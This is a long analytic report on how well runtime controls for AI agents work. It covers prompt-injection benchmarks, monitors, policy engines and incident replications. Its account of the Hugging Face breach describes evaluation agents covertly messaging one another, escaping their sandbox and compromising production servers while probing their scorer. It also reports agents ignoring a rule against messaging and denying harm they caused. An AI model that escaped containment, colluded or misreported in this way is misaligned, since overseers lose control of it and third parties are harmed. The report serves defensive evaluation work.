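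Insurers have several reasons to keep this information private. Knowing which customers are cheap to insure helps them set better prices than their competitors. Policyholders don't want their failures published, and legal settlements often require secrecy. Insurance for agents is also new and may have produced only a handful of claims, so even an anonymous description of one could reveal whose agent was involved.

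Insurers could avoid some of these problems by pooling their figures and publishing only totals. They would need to record claims in the same way. AIUC's submission suggests suitable categories, including the source of the failure, its consequences and the control that limited the loss. It also proposes measures of exposure, such as the number and type of financial actions an agent can take and the largest payment it can make. For refund agents, insurers might find it useful to publish the number and total cost of claims per million refunds, with separate figures for agents with and without a daily spending limit.

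## What do benchmark results for these controls show?

In benchmark tests, some controls stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but many of these controls also stop the agent from finishing ordinary work. Several of the best results come from researchers testing their own designs. A benchmark is a set of test cases with known right answers, so it can provide results now, while insurers' loss figures may take years to appear. How useful the results are to a buyer depends on what the testers counted.

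### Four measures, and the trouble with accuracy

Suppose the retailer's agent attempts 100,000 actions in a year, 100 of them harmful, and a control handles them like this:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate actions | 999 | 98,901 |

The retailer would want to know four things about the control:

- Missed harm is the share of harmful actions that the control allows. Here it is 10 out of 100, or 10%.
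- The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the control stops, which is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.
- Tasks completed is the share of whole jobs that the agent finishes correctly with the control in place. If a ticket takes ten actions and each has an independent 1% chance of a false block, almost 10% of tickets will run into one.
- Delay added is the extra time per action or per task, including any wait for a person's approval.

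Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor substitute for these measures. This control makes 98,991 correct decisions out of 100,000, an accuracy of just under 99%. A control that allowed everything would make only 100 mistakes and score 99.9% while preventing no harm. When harmful actions are rare, accuracy mostly measures how often a control allows legitimate ones.

Because harmful actions are rare, most blocks are also mistakes. For every harmful action this control stops, it stops about 11 legitimate ones. If each harmful action is a mistaken $60 refund and each false block takes $5 of staff time to fix, the control saves $5,400 a year and costs $4,995. With the same error rates, it would save far more than it costs if one of the harmful actions it stopped was the deletion of a live database.

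### How AgentDojo tests an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become the standard benchmark for prompt injection in agents. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It includes 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting produces 629 security cases.

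A security case in the bank might run as follows:

1. The agent receives its tools and a request to pay the December bill.
2. It opens the bill, in which the testers have hidden an instruction that serves the attacker's goal.
3. The agent makes whatever calls it chooses, and the simulated bank updates its accounts.
4. One short program checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted.

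These programs inspect the resulting state of the accounts, so the agent can't pass just by claiming success. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed checks instead of a language model judge because an instruction that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo has three measures: the share of tasks completed with no attack, the share completed under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of attacks that succeed. The third only approximates missed harm, because an attack can fail when the model doesn't act on it, leaving the control nothing to stop. Measuring what a control contributes requires also running the same agent without it.

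### Results on AgentDojo in 2026

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for six defences, including its own, the KAIROS monitor, which sits at the edge of the agent's sandbox. The monitor releases an action immediately if the details that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to its destination. It refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids and holds the rest. While an action is on hold, the agent continues with a stand-in result where possible. A second language model or a person reviews the task and the agent's steps so far and decides whether to release the action.

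With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside content as data | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside content | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Injection detector | A classifier looks for hidden instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
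| Progent | A model writes a tool policy for each task | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a program and restricts where data can flow | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | Holds doubtful actions until a second model decides | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which change only what the model reads, made little difference to security. CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. KAIROS did best overall, with an attack success rate about 6% of the undefended agent's and no measurable drop in ordinary tasks completed.

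Hempel and colleagues also ran a strict version of KAIROS that refused every action it would otherwise have held. Attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks because the additional refusals blocked about half of its useful work.

These results have weaknesses besides Hempel and colleagues testing their own system. They ran each configuration once, so small differences in the table may be noise. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may respond differently to both attacks and defences. More importantly, AgentDojo's tools exist only inside the test program, so there was no sandbox for KAIROS to guard. An adapter passed the agent's tool calls to the monitor instead. The test therefore measured how well KAIROS judges actions, but not whether an agent that writes its own code could get around it.

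Intercepting an action in the real implementation of KAIROS adds about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and about 1 millisecond to each web request. These figures don't include the wait for the second model's decision, which is longer.

A defence can also work well with one model and badly with another. In an experiment that used AgentDojo's tasks with different attacks, *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) found that enforcement reduced attack success from 50.7% to 2.5% with GPT-5.5, but only from 76.8% to 47.3% with Grok-4. The paper's explanation is that Grok-4 tended to hedge when it critiqued a proposed action, and that clear safety verdicts were harder to get on AgentDojo's more open-ended tasks. A buyer should therefore ask for results with the model it plans to use.

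Defences that score well on fixed tests can do worse against attackers who adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), adaptive attackers succeeded in 108 of 945 trials against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When the agent can't plan everything in advance

AgentDojo overstates how well some defences work because its tasks are predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting, so a defence can score well by making the agent stick to its first plan. AgentDojo's outside content also rarely includes helpful instructions, so a filter loses little by discarding every instruction it finds.

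In real work, an agent may need to follow instructions it finds on a website. For example, the carrier's website might require the retailer's agent to enter a postcode before it can see the delivery record. An agent that ignored this instruction would not find out what happened to the lamp, and one with a fixed plan might not have permission to follow it.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Each requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining them with attacker goals produces 560 security cases.

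Most of the ten defences tested did badly. Without any defence, the GPT-4o agent completed 53% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 38% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks. Progent reduced attack success to under 2%, but the agent completed only 7% of tasks, and with one of the injection detectors it completed none. Prompt sandwiching kept the agent useful but still let 31% of attacks succeed. Meta SecAlign, which is a model trained to resist hidden instructions rather than a control added around a model, had the best balance, completing 55% of tasks and letting 9% of attacks succeed.

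Hempel and colleagues later ran KAIROS, which wasn't one of the ten, on the same tasks. It reduced attack success to 1.7% and completed 51.7% of tasks with no attack, close to the undefended agent. Under attack, however, task completion fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, mainly because later steps often depended on actions that KAIROS was holding. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate, but those with two or more kept only 62%, so a short test would miss most of the drop.

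Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They also suspect that many newer models were trained on the standard attack text that both benchmarks use. If so, a low attack success rate may show only that the model was trained on that text.

### GovernBench and what zero misses can prove

Agents can take wrong actions even without prompt injection, and *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests a wider range of decisions. Its control, VeriWeave, compares each proposed action with a set of rules, then allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for review. A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. Actions that match no rule go to review, as do actions that lack the required evidence, such as an approved change request.

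Their benchmark, GovernBench, contains 60,000 artificial cases generated by a program, 2,000 from each of 30 random seeds. The cases cover public administration, healthcare, finance, software development and office work. A fixed set of rules determines the correct answer to each one.

VeriWeave's accuracy was 0.9888, with about 670 cases wrong. None of these errors allowed an action that VeriWeave should have denied or sent to review. Two conventional methods, which grant access according to a user's role or other attributes, had accuracies of 0.5864 and 0.4947.

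Much of the gap between VeriWeave and the two conventional methods comes from how the test was designed. The same people designed VeriWeave and the test, and the correct answers follow VeriWeave's principles about evidence and review, which the conventional methods have no way to represent.

GovernBench is better at showing which parts of VeriWeave matter. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the evidence check, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases. It wrongly allowed 21.2% when they removed the rule that denials take precedence, but only 0.08% when they removed the check for contradictory evidence.

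Finding no wrong permissions doesn't prove that VeriWeave never makes them. The rule of three is a shortcut for the earlier calculation about an agent that passed 900 tests. If a control misses no harmful actions in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about $3/n$.

Here $n$ should include only the cases that call for denial or review, not all 60,000, because a control can't wrongly allow an action that it ought to allow. The attribute-based method wrongly allowed 50.5% of all cases, so at least 30,300 call for denial or review. Using that minimum as $n$, the upper bound on VeriWeave's miss rate is 3 divided by 30,300, or about 0.01%.

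If companies put ten million comparable actions a year through VeriWeave, and it should stop or send to review every one, the bound would allow up to about 990 misses. Using all 60,000 cases would have understated that limit by about half, at 500. If the ten million were instead a company's total actions and only one in 1,000 was harmful, the bound would allow up to about one miss a year.

Even 990 could be too low, because the rule of three assumes the trials are independent and resemble the actions a company will face. GovernBench's cases all come from one generator, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues don't treat the 60,000 cases as independent draws from real life. A more cautious calculation counts each seed's batch of cases as one trial. With no misses in 30 batches, up to about 10% of new batches from the same generator could still contain one. No such calculation covers situations that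 nobody thought to build into the generator.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also ran a smaller test that relied less on their own rules. They wrote 150 cases based on European Union and Austrian law, and two people who couldn't see the systems' answers judged each case. The judges decided that 70 of the actions should not have gone ahead automatically. VeriWeave allowed none of them, but with so few cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.3% on its miss rate, or about 430,000 misses in ten million comparable actions.

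VeriWeave also sent 30 of the 80 legitimate actions to review, or 37.5%. The paper reports this as 20% because its denominator is all 150 cases. The retailer would care more about the 37.5%, which is the share of legitimate actions that would have to wait for a person.

VeriWeave also had no advantage over existing tools on this test. Amazon's authorisation language Cedar and a similar tool, Open Policy Agent, got the same score when given equivalent policies. The language model Gemma 4 also allowed none of the 70 actions, and it sent only one legitimate action to review. But its decisions, unlike VeriWeave's, can't be checked against explicit rules. The two human judges agreed on all 150 cases, which suggests that most were fairly clear-cut.

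VeriWeave took about 10 milliseconds per decision in a separate speed test, while Gemma averaged 1.34 seconds. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that these figures come from different set-ups. VeriWeave sent 30 legitimate actions to review, and for those, either delay would be trivial compared with the time a person needs to read a request.

### A bank's comparison of ten platforms

Companies usually buy access rules and injection filters as part of a whole platform. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten such platforms, including products from Google, Microsoft, H2O.ai and UiPath. Suppliers demonstrated their platforms analysing credit risk, answering questions from documents and automating processes.

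A panel scored each of ten platforms from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, such as planning, tool use and the ability to explain its behaviour. H2O.ai came first with 69.2 out of 90 and Squid AI last with 32.0. The platforms fell into three groups, and the groups didn't change when Ali and colleagues gave more weight to governance or ease of use.

The scores are weak evidence of quality and almost no evidence of safety. Ali and colleagues infer from the decimals in the averages that each platform had only about 3 to 10 raters. The bank helped suppliers prepare their demonstrations, so the panel saw each product at its best. In the credit-risk work, raters judged how well a platform adapted to the subject, not whether its answers were right. Nobody tested how the platforms behaved under attack.

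The scores also showed a strong halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Memory and support for open protocols are quite different, yet platforms that scored well on one nearly always scored well on the other. Ali and colleagues conclude that the nine scores measured only about one and a half separate qualities, and that the panel was partly rating presentation.

They propose testing essential controls before scoring anything else. A platform would have to pass every gate, including correct authorisation, complete audit records, resistance to prompt injection and a minimum level of reliability. No score for planning or ease of use could offset a failed authorisation control. Under this rule, a platform that scored 69 but let a support agent issue forbidden refunds would lose to one that scored 62 and passed every gate.

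This is the right rule for software that can move money, because a pleasant interface doesn't make an unauthorised payment less harmful. But the bank didn't apply it to the ten platforms, so nobody knows which would have passed. The gates also need enough trials to be meaningful. Ali and colleagues propose allowing no irreversible unsafe actions, but a platform that takes none in 100 relevant trials could still take them up to 3% of the time.

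They also recommend repeating each task, since an agent can succeed once by luck. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row.

The ten platforms didn't include OpenShell or Sentry, and Hempel, Li, Mohsenzadegan and their colleagues didn't test either product. Like OpenShell, KAIROS guards the edge of a sandbox, but its results depend on how it holds and judges doubtful actions, so NVIDIA's customers can't assume that OpenShell would perform as well.

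### Measuring safety and usefulness together

A single score can hide the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Hempel and colleagues rank defences by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. The undefended agent scores 43.8 and CaMeL scores 37.9, so the undefended agent ranks higher even though almost half of all attacks on it succeed, compared with 0.2% for CaMeL. Relying on that ranking would be reckless for an agent that pays suppliers, though it might be sensible for one that books meeting rooms.

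Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes reporting the two sides together without reducing them to one number. The five planes are the reasoning layer, which decides whether an action may go ahead, and the network, identity, endpoint and data controls that carry out the decision. For each system, testers would report:

| Safety | Usefulness |
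|---|---|
| How many of seven points in the agent's work the system can intervene at | Delay added to each action |
| Share of test attacks stopped | Share of actions sent to a person |
| Whether a delegated agent ever gets more authority than it should | Share of actions wrongly blocked |
| How well incomplete records still limit what the agent could have done | Share of intended uses that a company can actually put into production |

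Tallam adds three measures of how hard the system is to run, such as the time it takes to trace a disputed decision. One system would clearly beat another only if it was at least as good on both safety and usefulness and better on one of them. Otherwise the buyer would have to decide how much useful work to give up for extra protection.

Tallam also argues that safety and usefulness mostly don't conflict, because a regulated company won't deploy an agent without controls, and an agent that nobody deploys is useless. The last measure in the table reflects this argument, but a company may deploy more agents because it trusts a platform that doesn't deserve it. The score would then rise along with the company's exposure to harm.

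Tallam argues that controls only slightly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes, citing a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In the other tests, CaMeL completed 38% of AgentDojo's tasks and none of AgentDyn's. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the model, the settings and the tasks.

The proposed comparison also lacks an agent with no controls. It would compare the five-plane system against access controls, request-by-request authorisation, content filters and a defence like CaMeL. It could show which system is best but not how much harm any of them prevents. Companies may be unwilling to run an uncontrolled agent on live systems, but they can run one safely in a simulation.

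Tallam has so far tested only the core of the policy engine. It correctly calculated a delegated agent's authority in all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and averaged roughly 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. These tests are useful checks of the software, but they used models of the agent and the four enforcement planes instead of real ones, so they can't show whether the full system would reduce harm.

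### What a fair benchmark needs

A fair benchmark would keep most of its test cases secret, because vendors can tune their policies to cases they have seen and models can learn the standard attack text during training. The organisation running the test should publish a few examples to show the format, and should replace the secret cases regularly.

The test should also be independent of the vendors. A vendor may know best how to configure its own product, so testers could let it submit a configuration beforehand. Outsiders should then choose the cases, run the test and publish the result, even if it is embarrassing. They should also say how much help each vendor had, because most customers won't get the assistance that the bank gave its ten suppliers.

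Test tasks should resemble what agents do in practice, including long tasks, helpful instructions from outside and tools that sometimes fail. Tests should also cover failures that happen without an attacker. AgentDojo and the older InjecAgent benchmark test hidden instructions, but the Replit deletion involved no such instructions. Some of these cases could be rebuilt from real incidents.

Testers should also run every task without the platform. In AgentDyn, 37.8% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o, but only 11.9% succeeded against one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A vendor could add a useless control to the Claude agent, report an attack success rate of 12%, and make the control look effective compared with the GPT-4o result. Only testing the same agent without the platform would show that the control had no effect.

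Testers should report false blocks alongside missed harm. For the retailer, they might run 3,000 harmful requests and 3,000 ordinary tickets, all with and without the platform. If the platform missed none of the harmful requests, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 0.1% for requests like those in the test. If it also blocked legitimate actions in 300 of the ordinary tickets, the retailer could estimate how many staff it would need to handle them. Testers should count actions held for review separately from refusals, because a held refund will probably arrive late, while a refused one may never arrive.

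## Would these platforms have stopped the incidents that have happened?

NVIDIA says its platform might have stopped the best-known incident, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. At the launch of the Open Agent Safety Platform, Justin Boitano, who heads NVIDIA's enterprise computing business, told reporters that it "could have stopped the breach" if AI developers had used it early on to evaluate their models, adding the caveat "from what we know". ITPro and The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* quote him, but both also make the stronger claim that NVIDIA said the platform would have prevented the breach.

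Boitano's version is plausible, but it describes events that didn't happen. Researchers have tried to answer questions like this by judging from incident reports, simulating incidents with assumed probabilities, and rebuilding incidents and running agents in them. Only the last method produces new evidence about what agents do.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its products have. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never planned to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

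Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and agents that were stuck on these tasks did most of the damage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives this sequence:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. An OpenAI team saw some of this late that month.
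- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline and began to tighten access. It resumed the tests two days later.
- On 8 July, agents built a new message board on the same service and reached the internet.
- From 10 to 13 July, agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and used them to help break into the company's live systems.
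- On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

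Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many agents already had a way to produce their flags. They believed that ExploitGym's scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The version OpenAI used didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

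OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that NVIDIA said in July that Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 actions from the intrusion. These were logged events, and mistaking them for agents would overstate the size of the attacking group about 24 times.

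Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and they did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about which controls would have stopped them.

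### What would have to be true for NVIDIA's claim to hold

The platform could have helped only if OpenAI had been running it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests, and that it was not running the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on these ones. A laboratory that leaves its own monitors off might leave NVIDIA's controls off too. But OpenShell limits where an agent can go, which shouldn't interfere with measuring how well the agent attacks its assigned target, so OpenAI would have had less reason to switch it off.

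Someone would also have had to write the right policy. The agents needed software packages, so a sensible policy would have let them contact the service that supplied the packages. OpenAI had given them credentials for it, and they wrote their first notes there in May without exploiting any flaw. A policy that allowed downloads but refused uploads might have prevented those notes. OpenAI tried something similar on 5 and 6 July, when it restricted the requests that agents could make to the service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages there.

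The policy would also have had to cover the package service, which had its own internet connection that the agents used to get online. A supervisor that checks only the destination of each request would have allowed theirs, because they went to an approved service. OpenShell can also inspect the contents of a request, but someone would have had to specify which requests to refuse, or put the package service itself behind a policy.

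Even a good policy depends on enforcement software that can withstand attack. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. An enforcement program on that machine might have been compromised too. NVIDIA runs Sentry on a separate processor to reduce this danger, although Sentry is also software and could have flaws of its own. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which Perplexity told agents built on twelve models to attack its sandbox, and several got past its network policy.

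Finally, the platform would have had to stop the agents, because an alert had failed to. Staff investigated the June alert, recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board, and let the run continue. An automatic quarantine might have worked better, but the same staff might have told Sentry to permit behaviour they thought was harmless.

The claim could still be true. If OpenAI had used the platform from the start, with a strict policy for the package service and automatic shutdown, it could well have stopped the breach at one of several points. But neither report of Boitano's briefing includes a test of this.

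OpenAI has better evidence for its own controls. When it ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new test, adding the instructions and harness OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI ran these checks itself, after using the investigation's findings to improve its monitors, so hindsight may explain part of their success. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

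NVIDIA could do something similar, but it would need OpenAI's records. NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the victim, for about $13 billion, which should give it access to Hugging Face's logs. But those logs begin after the agents had left the sandbox, and NVIDIA's platform is meant to keep agents inside.

### Judging from the incident reports

The cheapest way to ask whether a control would have helped is to read what happened and decide. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, did this for 52 failures of agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026. For each one, they recorded which layer of the harness could have prevented or reduced the harm. They sort preventive controls by when and how they work:

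| Kind of control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Checks inputs and actions beforehand | Permission check |
| Detective | Watches during or after the action | Anomaly detection |
| Corrective | Responds once something has gone wrong | Automatic rollback |
| Structural | Limits what any action can affect | Sandbox |

They add that a harness should not mark a task as finished until it has checked the evidence, for example by running the code's tests. Only 2 of the 12 agent systems they examined documented such a requirement.

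Ng and colleagues conclude that cases like the Replit deletion and the Copilot flaw lacked a control outside the model. This kind of analysis also helps identify controls that would not have prevented a given incident. In one of their cases, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that a language model had invented. A sandbox would not have prevented that, but a program that looked up each citation could have.

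Hindsight makes it much less useful for showing that a control would have worked. Anyone who knows that an agent deleted a live database can name a check that would have blocked the deletion. The day before, they would have had to pick that check from thousands of possible ones, without blocking the deletions that developers need. A survey limited to what could have prevented each failure will nearly always identify a control, but it doesn't count the legitimate work that the control would have stopped.

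The result also depends on which account of the incident the coder believes. According to some reports, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent try to delete and recreate part of a cloud service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls instead. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and found two more that contradicted their own sources. When they had a language model label the causes of 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, its labels matched for only 55. Deciding what would have prevented an incident is harder than deciding what caused it, so coders would probably agree less often.

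### Simulating a breach

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, try to put numbers on the value of different controls. In their model, an incident like the Hugging Face breach requires five things to happen. The agent tries to cheat on its task, escapes its sandbox, gains usable access to something, keeps that access long enough to act, and does all this without anyone detecting it in time. The chance of an incident is the product of the five probabilities:

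$$p_{\text{incident}} = p_{\text{cheat}} \times p_{\text{escape}} \times p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{persist}} \times p_{\text{undetected}}$$

They ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of controls:

| Controls | Runs that ended in an incident | Compared with weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls throughout | 2.50% | |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% | 25% lower |
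| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% | 56% lower |
| Strong controls in every layer | 0.30% | 88% lower |

No agent took part in the simulation behind this table. Ozer and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, and they state that these are judgements and that the percentages don't predict real breaches. The table therefore isn't evidence that monitoring works better than isolation or that layers work best.

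The equation for escape shows how much the choices matter:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{escape}}}{1-p_{\text{escape}}} = -2.2 + 2.1 \times \text{capability} + 1.4 \times \text{isolation weakness}$$

Both inputs run from 0 to 1. For an agent of average capability (0.625) and a typical weak sandbox (0.71), the equation gives a 53% chance of escape. With perfect isolation (a weakness of 0), the same agent still escapes 29% of the time. Isolation therefore couldn't have reduced the number of incidents by much in any run of the simulation. Monitoring does better partly because it affects two of the five stages and because one of its effects has the largest weight in the model. Other equally reasonable weights could have put isolation ahead.

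Ozer and colleagues tested how much their results depend on their weights by randomly changing each one by up to 25%, 300 times. Layered controls came out best and weak controls worst every time. Apart from random noise, the model's structure guarantees this ranking, because strong controls always lower the risk and the layered set has the most of them. Changing a positive weight by 25% can't make it negative, so it can't reverse that effect. The size of the benefit was less certain, ranging from 74% to 98%.

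They also compare their results with a laboratory experiment in which models tampered with their own rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. They think this suggests their range isn't wildly wrong, but their figure for weak controls is 18 times higher than the experimental rate. The model also leaves out most shared failures, such as one configuration mistake that weakens several controls at once. It is most useful as a list of what to measure. For example, a laboratory could measure how often agents escape a given sandbox and replace the assumed 53% with the result.

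### Rebuilding incidents with ROGUE-AI

Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt the Replit deletion, have applied the same method to many other incidents with a system called ROGUE-AI. They treat an incident report as a claim about cause and effect. The report on Replit, for example, implies that agents delete live data more often when development work shares a database with the live site. For a model $M$, they define the effect of a hazard $H$ on a harm $h$ as

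$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

The first term is the probability of harm with the hazard present, and the second is the probability without it. "Do" means the researchers set the condition themselves, so no other difference between the two environments can explain the result. If agents cause harm in 40% of runs with the shared database and 1% without it, the effect is 39 percentage points.

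The system works like this:

1. Agents search for incident reports and compare each with the most detailed source they can find.
2. Another agent writes down what the report claims: the task, the environment, the hazard, the action and the harm.
3. A third agent builds an offline version with made-up data, along with a matched control that lacks only the hazard. A model from a different vendor reviews both.
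4. A deliberately careless script runs in each version. It must cause the harm when the hazard is present and must not cause it in the control.
5. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempt the task, three times in each version. Ordinary code then inspects the files, accounts or messages to decide whether harm occurred.

The last step matters because agents don't reliably report the harm they cause. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with a message that omitted or denied the harm.

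Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. This is strong evidence that the hazards, rather than the tasks alone, caused most of the harm.

The researchers also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but in the main runs, the five current models caused harm in only 57 of the 108, or 53%. The rest of the 89% comes from older or weaker models and from replications that the researchers adjusted after the first attempt failed, for instance by giving the agent more turns.

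Of the 72 incidents in their collection that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 involved prompt injection. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. A platform could therefore score well on a prompt-injection benchmark like AgentDojo and still miss most of the known harm.

Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained only 2%. This result favors platforms, because they change the agent's environment and not its model. The model can still matter a great deal in a single incident. In the Replit replication, agents wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 repeated sessions.

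### The part of the Hugging Face breach that outsiders could rebuild

The escape from OpenAI's sandbox depended on flaws in the company's infrastructure, so Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce it offline. They instead rebuilt an earlier step, in which isolated agents begin to communicate. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and made the task impossible for half of them by giving their decryption keys to other agents. A line in the configuration listed a message board, but nobody told the agents to use it.

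Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for help, the first within about a minute. In the matched control, the same line listed a read-only page, and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. When the researchers instead added a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. These runs also mentioned scoring, which the real reports don't, so the 39 of 50 isn't directly comparable with the 11 of 35.

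These results support part of NVIDIA's argument. Written instructions did not keep the agents apart, so keeping them apart would have required a control outside the model. But such a control depends heavily on its policy. If somebody had listed the board as an approved service, a platform would have let the agents keep writing to it.

### Which defences stopped the harm?

Wang and colleagues added defences to about half of their replications, mostly taken from the incident reports or from the vendors' own fixes. For some of them they also wrote an adapted version, in which the harmful action took a different form that might slip past the defence. Adding up the results for the five models gives:

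| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| A simulated user confirms each important action | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from and where it goes | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

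The rows cover different incidents, so they are not a fair ranking. OpenShell's rules most resemble the checks on tool calls, which worked well until the action changed form. In one replication, a check blocked the pages that a website had asked automated visitors to avoid. The adapted version put the same data on a page the check didn't cover, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. OpenShell refuses anything its policy doesn't allow, which should make this workaround harder.

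Small differences in design can also decide whether a control works. In the replication of a tool that turned malicious after the user approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name. When the approval applied to a hash of the tool's description, and the software checked that hash at every call, harm occurred in none of 16. A buyer who asked only whether the product "requires approval for tools" would get the same answer in both cases.

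The perfect result for confirmation probably overstates what companies would see. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, and it never got tired or clicked through a long queue of requests. GPT-5.6-luna also finished fewer tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence), although the other four models didn't show this drop.

These defences also had the benefit of hindsight, because many came from reports about the incidents they were supposed to stop. Wang and colleagues tested kinds of control, not commercial platforms, so a vendor can't claim these numbers for its own product.

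### Warnings about specific hazards

Agents often caused harm because they did not recognise the danger in an ordinary task. Wang and colleagues therefore tried attaching a warning to the output of each tool. In the Replit replication, the warning told the agent that the tests would erase the production database. They used replications in which a model had nearly always caused harm, so the rates are high:

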